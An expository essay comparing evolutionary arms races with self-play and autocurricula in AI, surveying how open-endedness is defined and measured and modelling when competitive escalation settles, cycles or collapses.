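# Arms races as drivers of open-ended capability: brain evolution and multi-agent self-play

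## What evolutionary arms races and self-generated curricula are

In evolutionary biology, an arms race is a sequence in which an adaptation in one party selects for a counter-adaptation in another, which then selects for a further adaptation in the first. Artificial intelligence researchers set up a similar process when they train a program against copies of itself, so every improvement also produces a stronger opponent. Some biologists think that rivalry within groups enlarged the human brain, and some AI researchers hope that machines can learn more through competition than people could teach them task by task.

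Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, illustrate the common idea with the board game Go. Suppose one person places black stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, trying to surround as much territory as possible with no opponent. The best plan is to place 72 stones along the edge, enclosing the other 289 points. A learner who works by trial and error will find this plan and then have nothing left to learn from the game. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the plan no longer works because the white stones get in the way, and the result is a game that has occupied people for millennia.

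Some solitary problems are very hard too. Factoring large numbers involves no opponent, and nobody has exhausted its difficulty. Go has a finite number of positions, so perfect play exists even if nobody knows it. But a second player supplies difficulty that nobody had to design. This mattered to Leibo and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, because researchers were training agents in hand-built mazes, foraging grounds and memory tests, and the agents could become only as clever as those environments demanded. Leibo and colleagues call the labour of producing ever more environments the "problem problem".

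### Selection when the other party adapts

Individuals in a population differ, and their offspring inherit some of the differences. Some of these inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves, and variants that leave more become more common. This is natural selection. Biologists call an individual's success at leaving offspring its fitness. Brady, Bolnick and colleagues (2019), in *Causes of maladaptation*, compare natural selection to archery, with individuals as the arrows and the fittest combination of traits as the centre of the target. The arrows may miss the centre, and the target may also move, for example because the climate shifts or because the population's own growth or evolution changes which traits are fittest.

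A population can change the selection pressures on itself through frequency-dependent selection, in which the fitness of a type depends on how common it is. Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, give the geneticist Ronald Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio as an example. Every child has one mother and one father, so when daughters outnumber sons, the average son leaves more children than the average daughter, and parents who produce sons have the advantage. The advantage disappears as sons become more common. Bluffs work in a similar way. Some female white-necked jacobins, a species of hummingbird, look like the more aggressive males and so get more nectar. Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026), in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, class this as deceptive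 mimicry, which becomes less beneficial as mimics become more numerous relative to the males they resemble.

Under frequency dependence, selection can favour a type without making the population any better off. Svensson and Connallon show this with a small model of a population with two types, A and B, where A makes up a share *p*. The fitness of A is *V* − *pa*, which falls as A spreads, while the fitness of B stays at *V*(1 − *s*). Type A spreads until *p* reaches *Vs*/*a*, where the two types are equally fit, but average fitness peaks at half that share. With *V* = 1, *a* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2, a population that is almost all B has an average fitness of 0.8. The average rises to 0.82 when A makes up a fifth of the population. A is still fitter than B at that point, so it keeps spreading to two fifths, and the average falls back to 0.8.

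In coevolution, two or more populations, or members of one population, exert selection pressure on one another. Queller and Strassmann (2018), in *Evolutionary Conflict*, picture a cheetah and an impala on separate fitness peaks, yoked together so that any step up by one drags the other down. They add that changes in the physical environment tend to be slow and to go in random directions, while an enemy's evolution usually pulls an organism away from its optimum.

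Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, defined an arms race by this kind of feedback. An adaptation in one lineage (a line of descent, such as a species) changes the selection pressure on another, which then evolves a counter-adaptation. If this occurs reciprocally, it may lead to a runaway escalation, which is the arms race. Dawkins and Krebs wanted to explain why evolution ever keeps going in one direction. In a passage that Wadhawan (2013) reprints in *Evolutionary Arms Races and the Life-Dinner Principle*, they argue that a lineage adapting only to its physical surroundings would follow them back and forth, and that a trend in one direction would be as likely to reverse as to continue. Evolution keeps a consistent direction, they argue, because "adaptations in one lineage call forth counter-adaptations in others".

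In races between species, the two sides usually evolve different abilities, as when a predator gets better at catching prey and the prey gets better at escaping. Dawkins and Krebs give the example of cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests. When hosts reject strange eggs, selection favours cuckoos whose eggs look like the hosts' own, and this in turn favours hosts that are better at spotting cuckoo eggs. One lineage may out-evolve the other if it is under stronger selection (the "life-dinner principle"). Dawkins and Krebs expected little racing between species that compete at the same thing, because such competitors tend to diverge into different ways of life.

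Rivals within a species more often compete at the same task. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) note in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* that a male who wins a fight may gain mates, dominance rights or territory. If the male with the larger weapon tends to win, the best weapon size depends on the size of other males' weapons, which Queller and Strassmann use to explain why many male weapons look excessive. The winners' genes also spread through the population the rivals share, so the next generation has to compete with the winners' descendants. Accounts of the human brain as a product of rivalry for rank describe this type of race, with cunning as the weapon.

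Plenty of competition falls outside the definition. Queller and Strassmann observe that faster cheetahs can replace slower ones over generations without conflict between them, except when two cheetahs go after the same prey. Dawkins and Krebs did not suggest that most evolutionary change results from arms races, and it is still hard to say how much does. *Approximate Bayesian estimation of coevolutionary arms races* finds the evidence for races convincing in some well-studied cases, but much weaker on how common, reciprocal and intense they are across life as a whole.

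### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a number, the reward, which the designers have defined as a measure of success. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training changes the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. It usually aims to maximise a sum in which later rewards count for less, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on, with γ a little below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

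*Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) notes that the standard mathematics assumes a stationary task. This is reasonable for a maze, but it means that learning stops once the agent has mastered the maze, because no further improvement earns more reward. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) starts its case for training many agents together from this limitation.

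In self-play, designers specify a game's rules and a reward for winning, and the agent plays against copies of itself. The first version moves more or less at random. Training makes the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's less likely. The improved version then plays a copy of itself or an earlier version and learns to exploit its opponent's mistakes, which gives it a reason to stop making the same mistakes. Leibo and colleagues stress that such an opponent is always of suitable strength. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and learns little about which moves were better, whereas a beginner who plays an equal wins about half.

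Let *J*(π, ρ) be the expected reward of an agent with policy π against an opponent with policy ρ. While ρ is fixed, *J* depends only on π and has a maximum, as in solitaire Go. When the opponent changes ρ, the policy that maximizes *J* can change, even though the reward rule, such as one point for a win, stays the same. An objective that shifts in this way is called nonstationary.

Self-play took programs to superhuman strength in backgammon, Go, chess and shogi. But an agent that trains only against its latest self may forget how to beat older versions, and strategies that had died out can then succeed again. Leibo and colleagues report that successful algorithms therefore keep a large and varied set of past opponents. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) compares three ways to train a controller: against only the newest adversary, against all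 earlier adversaries in random order, and with the controller and adversary learning at the same time. It uses "arms race" only for the first method, a narrower meaning than the one biologists use.

Engineers also use "arms race" in the biologists' sense, which does not require a strict winner and loser. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), 32 simulated drivers share one policy, and each plays either a probing or a neutral role for a whole episode. As the neutral drivers adapt, the probing drivers must escalate to keep earning their reward. The neutral drivers get no reward for resisting, but both groups are still under pressure to adapt to each other.

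### Autocurricula

In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of training tasks arranged to help an agent learn, typically from easy to hard. An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that adapting agents create for one another without a designer setting it. Leibo and colleagues trace it to "the coupled adaptation dynamics of interacting adaptive units", where a unit can be an evolving species, a learning program or a society whose customs change. They define a challenge as a change in how well one policy does relative to others, so it can be an opportunity as well as a threat. For example, an animal that reaches an uninhabited island may succeed with ways of foraging that would have failed among competitors at home.

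Leibo and colleagues distinguish between learning which strategy to choose and learning how to carry it out through elementary actions such as steps and turns. Whenever a rival changes strategy, the best reply changes, and the player has to learn how to execute a reply it may never have needed before. The player doesn't need to set aside time to experiment, because what works best keeps changing and pursuing it leads to new situations. They call this "exploration by exploitation", and they think it can push a learner off a mediocre solution where it would otherwise have stayed.

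Many challenges come from rivals outside the unit, as in a two-player game or a race between predator and prey. Others come from conflict inside a group. Leibo and colleagues describe a shared fishery, where each boat gains by catching more but the fish run out if every boat does so. One boat's restraint makes no difference, so the group needs a rule and a penalty for breaking it. Enforcing the rule takes effort, and each member would prefer that someone else do it. Any body set up to enforce the rule must itself be monitored. Each solution creates a new cooperation problem at a higher level, which can produce an autocurriculum. The two sources also interact: ant colonies that compete with other colonies do better if they limit conflict among their own workers.

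Leibo and colleagues do not claim that autocurricula are enough to produce cumulative innovation. Some autocurricula cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so that agents repeatedly learn and unlearn the same things. Autocurricula should also occur throughout the animal kingdom, yet only humans have accumulated innovations. They attribute this to humans' exceptionally long cultural memory, which lets a society avoid repeating itself. If they are right, competition creates new problems to solve, but cumulative innovation also requires a way to preserve the solutions.

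### The argument in four premises

The case for arms races as a source of open-ended ability has four premises:

1. Competition makes the objective move.
2. A moving objective keeps posing new problems.
3. Solving those problems accumulates general ability.
4. Nobody wrote those abilities into the objective.

Learners can develop abilities beyond what their designers specify. The specification here is everything designers write down to steer learning: the reward, the rules, the environment and the tests.

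Much of the support for the claim that competition moves the objective is mathematical. When the best reply in a game depends on what the opponent does, a change of opponent changes the problem. Exceptions include games where one strategy is best against every opponent, and a contest can also settle into an equilibrium where neither side gains by changing. Biologists can test the claim directly in living things by exposing hosts to parasites from earlier and later dates and checking whether the outcome depends on the date.

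Testing whether the problems stay new requires an agreed definition of "new" and evidence over long periods. That evidence has to come from fossil sequences, microbes that evolve for many generations in the laboratory, long runs of simulated evolution and the histories of self-play training. Studies of bacteria and the viruses that infect them give mixed answers. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* distinguishes arms race dynamics, in which resistance and infectivity build on what came before and widen in range, from fluctuating selection. Even a race that escalates may eventually stop because fitness costs rise and bodies have physiological limits, according to the review *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*. For artificial agents, *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* allows for unbounded growth "in theory", limited by the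 strategies the environment permits and what the agents can learn.

The premise about general ability makes two claims: that solutions build up, and that they are useful outside the contest that produced them. A mollusc whose shell thickens under attack satisfies at most one of these. The Red Queen hypothesis gives a further reason for doubt. As *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes it, species must continually evolve to survive their evolving enemies, while their average fitness does not change. Ability can also grow without escalation. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) reports that coevolving populations explored new behaviour without escalating, and that increasingly intelligent strategies evolved along the way. For animals, evidence on the premise comes from comparisons of brain size across species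 and measurements of fossil skulls, while for trained agents the relevant test is performance on tasks they were not trained on.

The evidence for the last premise has to come from trained systems. Nobody designed evolution's objective, so the premise is true of every living thing, but that tells us nothing about engineering. With trained systems, researchers can compare what the designers wrote with what the agents learnt to do, as they have done with agents that play hide-and-seek. The result depends on what counts as specifying an ability. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learnt Go by self-play, rediscovered several of the corner sequences that human experts use, known as joseki, and later dropped some of them in favour of new variations. Its designers wrote none of these sequences down, but they did program in the rules of Go, which determine how strong each sequence is. If whatever follows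 from the rules counts as specified, no Go program can outgrow its specification. The conclusion is true of Go only if "specify" is limited to what the designers could have described or checked beforehand.

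## How open-endedness is defined and measured

Open-endedness is the continued production of new things that an observer can still learn from. Exact definitions differ in what they count, who judges it and over how long a period. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, list four candidate definitions from earlier work: ongoing novelty, unbounded evolution, growing complexity, and a defining feature of life. They object that terms such as "novelty" and "complexity" are themselves hard to define. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, report considerable agreement on the outward signs of open-ended evolution, but less on what a system needs to show them.

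### Change, novelty, complexity and capability

A population changes when its members differ from those of a short time earlier. It produces novelty when something appears in it for the first time. Complexity is the amount of detail in its members that affects how they work. Capability is how well they do a fixed task. Simulations in *The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) show that a rise in one of these is weak evidence of a rise in another.

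Dolson and colleagues evolved populations of 200 strings, each 20 bits long. Each bit's contribution to a string's fitness depended on the next three bits in a randomly set way, so there were many fitness peaks (strings fitter than any string one bit away). In the standard version, the population climbed a peak and mostly stayed there. In another version, similar strings lowered one another's fitness, which gave rare strings an advantage. This population kept changing, but by the end it produced no more new strings than the standard one, presumably because it was cycling among strings it had already found. Doubling the mutation rate kept new strings appearing but lowered complexity, because mutations kept moving strings off their peaks.

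Complexity in these tests is the number of bits whose alteration would lower a string's fitness. On any fitness peak, altering any of the 20 bits lowers fitness, so a string on a low peak is as complex as one on the best peak. Complexity can therefore reach its maximum while capability stays well below its own. Complexity can also fall while capability rises. In Avida, a system in which small computer programs compete to copy themselves, complexity rose early, then fell and levelled out when selection favoured only efficient copying, probably because simpler code copied faster.

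In the very long run, continued novelty may still require greater complexity. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, argue that the possibilities at any one level of complexity eventually run out, so a process that produces novelty forever must become more complex. This argument allows temporary declines in complexity. *Zipf's law, unbounded complexity and open-ended evolution* (2016) gives a general definition that also allows them, and proves that every unbounded process meeting it contains one that meets a stricter definition.

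### A definition with an observer in it

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness through prediction. A system produces a sequence of artifacts *X*₁, *X*₂, *X*₃ and so on. An artifact can be anything, such as an aircraft design, a scientific paper or a policy for playing a game. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time *t* fits a statistical model to them and uses it to predict the artifact at a later time *T*. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures how bad that prediction was, and E stands for the average over chance. The system shows novelty if

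∀*t*, ∀*T* > *t*, ∃*T*′ > *T*: E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

In words, freeze the observer's model at any moment and pick any later artifact. There is always an artifact further on that the frozen model predicts even worse. The system is learnable if

∀*T*, ∀*t* < *T*, ∀*t*′ with *t* < *t*′ < *T*: E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

An observer predicts an artifact better after seeing more of what came before it. A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if it is novel and learnable.

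Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student reading another laboratory's papers. Someone who knows only Newton's mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper makes the next one less surprising. The loss function expresses what the observer finds interesting, so the student may ignore a paper's font and attend closely to its method. The observer has to choose the loss function without knowing the system, because otherwise they could discard the system's artifacts and grade their own inventions.

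Random noise fails the definition because it lacks novelty. Every frame on a television that shows uniform noise comes from the same distribution, which the observer can learn, so a frozen model does no worse on the thousandth frame than on the tenth. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, each switch may surprise the observer, but the system isn't learnable because the old channels don't help to predict the next one.

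Suppose a self-play run loops from rock to paper to scissors and back, one policy per step. Once the observer has recognised the loop, the loss is zero for every later policy, so novelty fails. The result changes if the timing is random. Suppose that at each step the current policy has a one-half chance of staying and a one-half chance of being replaced by the policy that beats it. The observer knows this rule, and the loss is surprise in bits (minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what happened). An observer who sees rock now can expect 1 bit of surprise one step ahead, 1.5 bits two steps ahead and about 1.56 bits three steps ahead. The expected surprise keeps rising towards 1.585 bits, the surprise of a blind guess among three options, but never reaches it. Some later policy is therefore always harder to predict, and an observer who waits always predicts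 any given later policy better, so a randomly timed loop through three strategies satisfies both formulas.

The loop passes because the loss only has to keep rising, however slightly. Requiring a minimum rise would exclude it, and Hughes and colleagues expect several variants of their definition to be useful. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) sets a similar condition, that increasingly valuable performance must require new information at a rate that does not approach zero. The loop would seem to fail this condition, because a player who tracks it needs new information at every step but never wins more often than before. The paper also shows that neither unbounded rewards nor an infinite set of actions is enough to make learning open-ended.

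Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended for a human observer. The artifacts are its successive policies during training. The later ones play winning moves that professionals would rarely choose, which suggests novelty. People who study the program's games improve their results against it, which suggests learnability, yet newer policies still beat them. This evidence comes from game results, and Hughes and colleagues do not measure the prediction loss itself. Whether AlphaGo counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. An oracle who knows perfect play, and tracks only how often each policy wins against it, would find none of the policies novel. An average player would at some point stop learning from them.

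For biological evolution, the artifacts can be new species in order of appearance, and the observer a naturalist who knows life up to some date. Soros and Stanley remark that giraffes could not have evolved before trees. A naturalist who knew only single cells would have predicted trees badly and giraffes worse, but one who knew trees and leaf-eating mammals would have predicted giraffes better. Both conditions, novelty and learnability, look plausible, and because species inherit traits from their ancestors, earlier species help predict later ones. The conditions are hard to check, however, because Hughes and colleagues approximate the average over chance by watching identical copies of a system, and there is only one biosphere. Laboratory populations come closer to providing such copies. In one experiment, twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have evolved separately from a single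 ancestor for more than 60,000 generations.

Other AI research already uses the definition. *ROTATE* (2025) presents a method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners and argues that the method meets the definition. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts much the same formulas but places many current systems on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents.

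### Counting adaptations that persist

An older approach counts what survives instead of using an observer's predictions. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) attaches a counter to each component of an evolving system, which can be a genotype (an individual's inherited make-up) or a family of species. The counter goes up by one for each time step the component exists, on the reasoning that an innovation that makes a difference will persist.

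Bedau and colleagues compute three statistics from the counters. Diversity is the number of components present. Mean cumulative activity is the sum of their counters divided by diversity. New activity is the sum of only the counters in a narrow band just above a threshold, also divided by diversity, so it reflects components that have recently lasted long enough to count as adaptations. If three genotypes have counters of 100, 60 and 8, diversity is 3 and mean activity is 56. With a band from 50 to 70, new activity is 60 divided by 3, or 20.

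The threshold has to separate adaptation from luck. For a simulation, Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow", a copy with the same births, deaths and mutation rate but in which reproduction is random, so anything that survives there does so by luck. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* applies this to a simulated ecosystem and sets the threshold where the activity distributions of the real and shadow runs cross. This gave a threshold of 50, whereas earlier studies had used an arbitrary 10. Between 10 and 50 the two distributions were nearly equal, so the old threshold had counted survival by luck as adaptation.

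Bedau and colleagues sort long-term evolution into three classes: no adaptive activity, bounded activity and unbounded activity. In the unbounded class, diversity grows without limit and new activity stays above zero. The fossil record of animal and plant families falls into this class, but Echo, a simulated world in which agents fight, trade and mate, does not. The comparison is not quite even because the fossil record has no shadow run, a control in which selection is random. Bedau and colleagues instead assume that any family that left fossils was adaptively successful.

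Dolson and colleagues point out that selection can also preserve a component unchanged indefinitely, so that its counter keeps growing while the same component soon disappears from the shadow run. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), which simulates a world of evolving moving patterns, therefore also uses a measure that ignores periods of stasis. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) gives the formula: whenever a component's share of the population rises from *p*(*t* − 1) to *p*(*t*), add the square of the difference, and otherwise add nothing. The results depend on how often one samples the population. A population that cycles through rock, paper and scissors also keeps scoring indefinitely, because one type or another is always increasing.

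In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built toy models that eventually met the test for unbounded activity, but they were so unimpressive that he concluded open-ended evolution must involve something more. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) points out that activity statistics don't show whether new activity builds on earlier innovations or merely replaces them. The claim that arms races accumulate ability depends on new activity building on earlier innovations.

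### Outlasting repetition

Adams and colleagues start from the fact that a finite system with fixed rules must eventually repeat itself. They use cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours, according to one of 256 possible rules. A row of *w* cells has 2^*w* possible patterns, so a row of seven cells with a fixed rule must start repeating within 128 steps.

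They call one row the organism and let something outside it change its rule from step to step. The organism shows unbounded evolution if its sequence of patterns, or of rules, runs past 2^*w* steps without repeating, where *w* is the row's width. It shows innovation if no isolated row of the same width, under any single fixed rule, could have produced its sequence of patterns. A system counts as open-ended only if it meets both conditions. In some runs the organism's next rule depended on its own pattern and rule and on a second row, the environment. In others the next rule depended only on the environment, and in a third group random flips altered the rule. The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that were open-ended.

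| Source of the organism's rule changes | Width 3 | Width 4 | Width 5 | Width 6 | Width 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself and an environment of equal width | 0.02 | 0.38 | 3.41 | 0.03 | 1.06 |
| Itself and an environment 2.5 times as wide | 28.14 | 9.65 | 8.64 | 5.82 | 5.34 |
| The environment alone | 42.47 | 11.54 | 10.43 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Random flips | 7.42 | 1.05 | 2.76 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

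At a width of eight or more, Adams and colleagues found no open-ended runs when the environment alone set the rule. When the organism's own state helped set it, enlarging the environment produced more open-ended runs. They conclude that dependence on one's own state is the only one of these mechanisms that scales. The organism and environment do not coevolve, however, because the environment row follows a fixed rule and never responds to the organism.

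More than 99 per cent of the runs with random flips or an environment-only rule counted as innovative, so the innovation condition excludes little in small systems. Neither condition requires the new patterns to be useful, or even more complex. The test also quickly becomes impractical as systems grow. A row of 100 cells has about 10³⁰ patterns, so it could take far too long to see whether it repeats. For such systems, Adams and colleagues suggest measuring innovation as a proxy.

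*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) proposes a measure, Ω(*T*), that works on short runs. It counts the distinct outcomes a system reaches within a moving window of time, weighted for recurrence, to tell sustained novelty from a brief burst. *A Matter of Time* (2026) uses a more demanding test, syntactic open-endedness, which a system passes if its novelty continues to exceed what a fixed, finite description could generate.

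This last test matters for self-play because the rules of a game are a fixed description. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, distinguishes exploratory, expansive and transformational open-endedness, drawing on a scheme by the computer scientist Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues. In Banzhaf's scheme, novelty can be variation within the model that describes a system, a change to the model, or a change to the framework in which people write such models. A surprising new opening in Go is variation within the model, because the board, the legal moves and the meaning of a win stay the same. A program can therefore meet Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness and still be only exploratory.

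### Counting new types and new challenges

The MODES measures of Dolson and colleagues come with a simpler filter than the shadow run. At each checkpoint they keep only the components that still have descendants a set number of generations later. They then compute four numbers:

- Change is the number of these components that were not in the previous checkpoint's set.
- Novelty is the number that were not in any earlier set.
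- Complexity is the largest number of informative sites in any one component, where a site is informative if removing or altering it lowers fitness.
- Ecology is the Shannon entropy of the components' shares, −Σ *P* log₂ *P*, which is 1 bit for two equally common components and 2 bits for four.

Suppose three checkpoints yield the sets {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}. At the third, change is 1 because A was missing from the second set, but novelty is 0 because A was in the first. A population that keeps cycling among old types therefore has a positive change score but a novelty score of zero. The activity formula that rewards rising shares cannot show this difference.

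In a population of *N* individuals without sex or selection, the median wait until everyone descends from a single earlier individual is 2*N* generations, so a shorter filter still keeps some lineages that survived by luck. None of the four numbers measures capability, and the complexity score also misses sites that matter only in combination, because it tests sites one at a time.

ANNECS, short for "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved", includes a test of skill. It comes from *Enhanced POET* (2020), a system that invents obstacle courses and trains simulated walkers on them. According to *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022), an environment counts only if it is neither too easy nor too hard and some agent eventually solves it. The original POET's count rose about as fast as Enhanced POET's at first, but it levelled off after about 20,000 iterations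 because the course generator could produce only a few regular kinds of obstacle. Enhanced POET had a richer generator, and its count was still climbing at the end of its runs.

Because the count is cumulative, it can never fall, and only its slope is informative. The system judges difficulty against its own agents, so the threshold for "too easy" shifts as they improve. Different specialists may solve different courses, so a rising count does not show that any single agent is becoming more generally capable.

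### Proposed conditions

Soros and Stanley ask what a world must have before open-ended evolution can happen in it. They propose four necessary conditions and leave open whether these are sufficient:

1. Individuals must meet some nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce, so that the population cannot decay into triviality. On Earth the criterion is to build and maintain a working reproductive apparatus.
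2. New kinds of individuals must create new ways of meeting the criterion, as trees did for giraffes. No human designer could supply an endless ladder of tasks.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world. Any outside authority that decided for them would have to foresee opportunities that don't exist yet.
4. The size and complexity of individuals must have no limit in principle.

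Soros and Stanley tested their proposed conditions for open-ended evolution in Chromaria, a simulated world in which coloured creatures must find a spot matching their own colours before they can reproduce. Each creature that succeeds stays there and adds its colours to the world, which gives later creatures new places to settle. Evolution stagnated when Soros and Stanley removed one of the conditions. Dolson and colleagues report that Soros later tested the first three conditions and found strong evidence that change and novelty in Chromaria require all three. These results support the conditions, but they come from one artificial world and don't show that the conditions hold everywhere.

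An arms race fits the second condition well. But Soros and Stanley deliberately leave out any ranking of individuals against one another. They argue that nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to others, so a process that rewards only the better competitor may eliminate a lineage that would have led to further discoveries. On this view, competition creates new opportunities but leaves fewer lineages to use them.

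### Whose judgement, and for how long

If open-endedness depends on an observer, two people can disagree about the same system without either being wrong. Hughes and colleagues accept this, but argue that whether a system is open-ended can be measured once the observer is specified. For human observers, an experiment could test how well people predict what a system does next. They leave open whether all reasonable observers would agree, but suggest that these observers might if their predictions eventually approximated Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation and favours the simple ones.

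Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham raise the more fundamental objection that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure defined beforehand, a point that *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) takes up. The MODES complexity score, for example, counts informative sites in a single component, so it might miss the merging of separate organisms into a new kind of individual. Dolson and colleagues say they would welcome a measure of such transitions. The measure used by Hughes and colleagues is less vulnerable because its observer's model keeps learning, but its loss function has to be fixed in advance, and a new feature to which that function gives no weight will never register as novel.

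Time is a harder limit, because definitions of endlessness cover all future time and every run stops. Hughes and colleagues therefore call a system finitely open-ended up to some time horizon. For AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a world with 25 billion task variants, that horizon is about a month, when its novelty reached a plateau. Dolson and colleagues recommend fitting several curves to the data and checking whether the best one has an upper limit, which is better than judging a plateau by eye. Fitness in the *E. coli* experiment follows a curve with no upper limit, but the fit covers only the generations observed so far and would not reveal a constraint that takes effect later. The original POET ran into such a constraint, yet a researcher who had stopped both versions of POET well before 20,000 iterations would have seen little difference between them.

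### Relative and absolute progress

Absolute progress is improvement against a fixed standard, while relative progress is improvement against the current competitors. Elo ratings, used in chess, measure only relative progress. A player rated *R*_A has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)) against a player rated *R*_B. The expected score depends only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction.

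In self-play, Elo ratings can keep rising without real progress. A player who scores 76 per cent against an opponent is rated about 200 points higher. Suppose paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, each with a score of 76 per cent. If researchers rate each new policy only against its predecessor, paper is rated about 200 points above rock, scissors about 400 above, and rock, when it returns, about 600 above its own first rating. A tournament among all three would give them equal ratings. Elo assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Strength in this example is cyclic, so a single number per player cannot represent it.

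Playing the newest agent against a wide pool of past versions exposes such loops, but once it beats every old version almost every time, the results are a poor measure of further improvement. Ratings can also miss progress. If all players in a pool improve at the same pace, their skill grows while their ratings stay level, as average fitness does under the Red Queen hypothesis.

Games against a perfect player would measure a Go program's skill, but nobody has a perfect player. Researchers therefore use imperfect fixed standards, such as games against human experts or, for AdA, test environments kept out of training. A good result on one of these can still leave weaknesses undetected. Hughes and colleagues note that a search for weaknesses in copies of AlphaZero, which plays at a superhuman level, found winning strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

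## What mathematical models say about when competition escalates, cycles or stops

The formula behind Elo ratings can also model a simple arms race. Suppose each contestant has one trait, such as horn length or playing skill, and only the difference between two contestants' traits affects who wins. A contestant with trait *x* beats a rival with trait *y* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(*x* − *y*))). Equal rivals each win half their contests, and a contestant with a lead of one unit wins 73 per cent. A win adds 1 to a contestant's payoff, and the trait subtracts (*c*/2)*x*², so each further increase in the trait subtracts more than the last. The model is an illustration and does not describe any particular animal or program.

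### How costs stop a race

When two rivals are level, a small increase in *x* raises the chance of winning by a quarter of that increase and raises the cost by *cx* times the increase. Each side therefore gains by growing the trait until *cx* reaches 1/4, so the race settles at *x* = 1/(4*c*), or 2.5 when *c* = 0.1. Each side still wins half its contests, as it did when both traits were zero, but a cost of 0.3125 cuts its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.19. A contestant that dropped to zero alone would avoid the cost but win only 8 per cent of contests, for a payoff of 0.08. Both sides would be better off if neither grew the trait, but neither gains by dropping out alone.

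When the trait is less burdensome (a lower *c*), the race leaves both sides worse off. At the resting point, the trait reduces each side's payoff by 1/(32*c*), so halving *c* doubles the reduction. With *c* = 0.05, the race would rest at 5 and the reduction would be 0.625, more than the expected winnings. Either side would then do better by dropping to zero, even though it would lose almost every contest, so the race collapses.

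The collapse does not last, because a rival whose trait is at zero is easy to beat. If the two contestants take turns choosing their best reply, starting from zero, the trait climbs to about 2.0, 3.3, 4.2 and 4.7. The next best reply is about 0.2, and the climb starts again. The contestant with the larger trait is always more likely to win in this model, so strength is transitive, but the race still cycles because of the burden the trait places on its owner.

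With no penalty, the race never stops, because a small increase is worth the same at any level. Both sides keep growing, while each still wins half its contests. With any positive penalty of this form, the race either settles or collapses. Models of human brain size include a penalty of this kind because brain tissue uses a lot of energy.

### Unequal stakes

In the model so far, both sides compete for the same prize, but a predator and its prey have different stakes in a chase. Dawkins and Krebs named this difference the life-dinner principle, after Aesop's fable in which the rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A fox can still breed after losing a chase and a rabbit cannot, so selection for speed should be stronger on rabbits.

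In the cost model, unequal stakes lead to a smaller race and a stable imbalance, with the two traits settling in the same ratio as the stakes. If winning is worth 1 to the prey and 0.5 to the predator, with *c* = 0.1 for both, the prey's trait settles at about 2.0 and the predator's at about 1.0, and the prey escapes 73 per cent of the time. Equal stakes of 1 would take both traits to 2.5. The prey's trait stops rising earlier when the predator has less at stake because the prey already has a lead, and extending a lead is worth less than gaining one.

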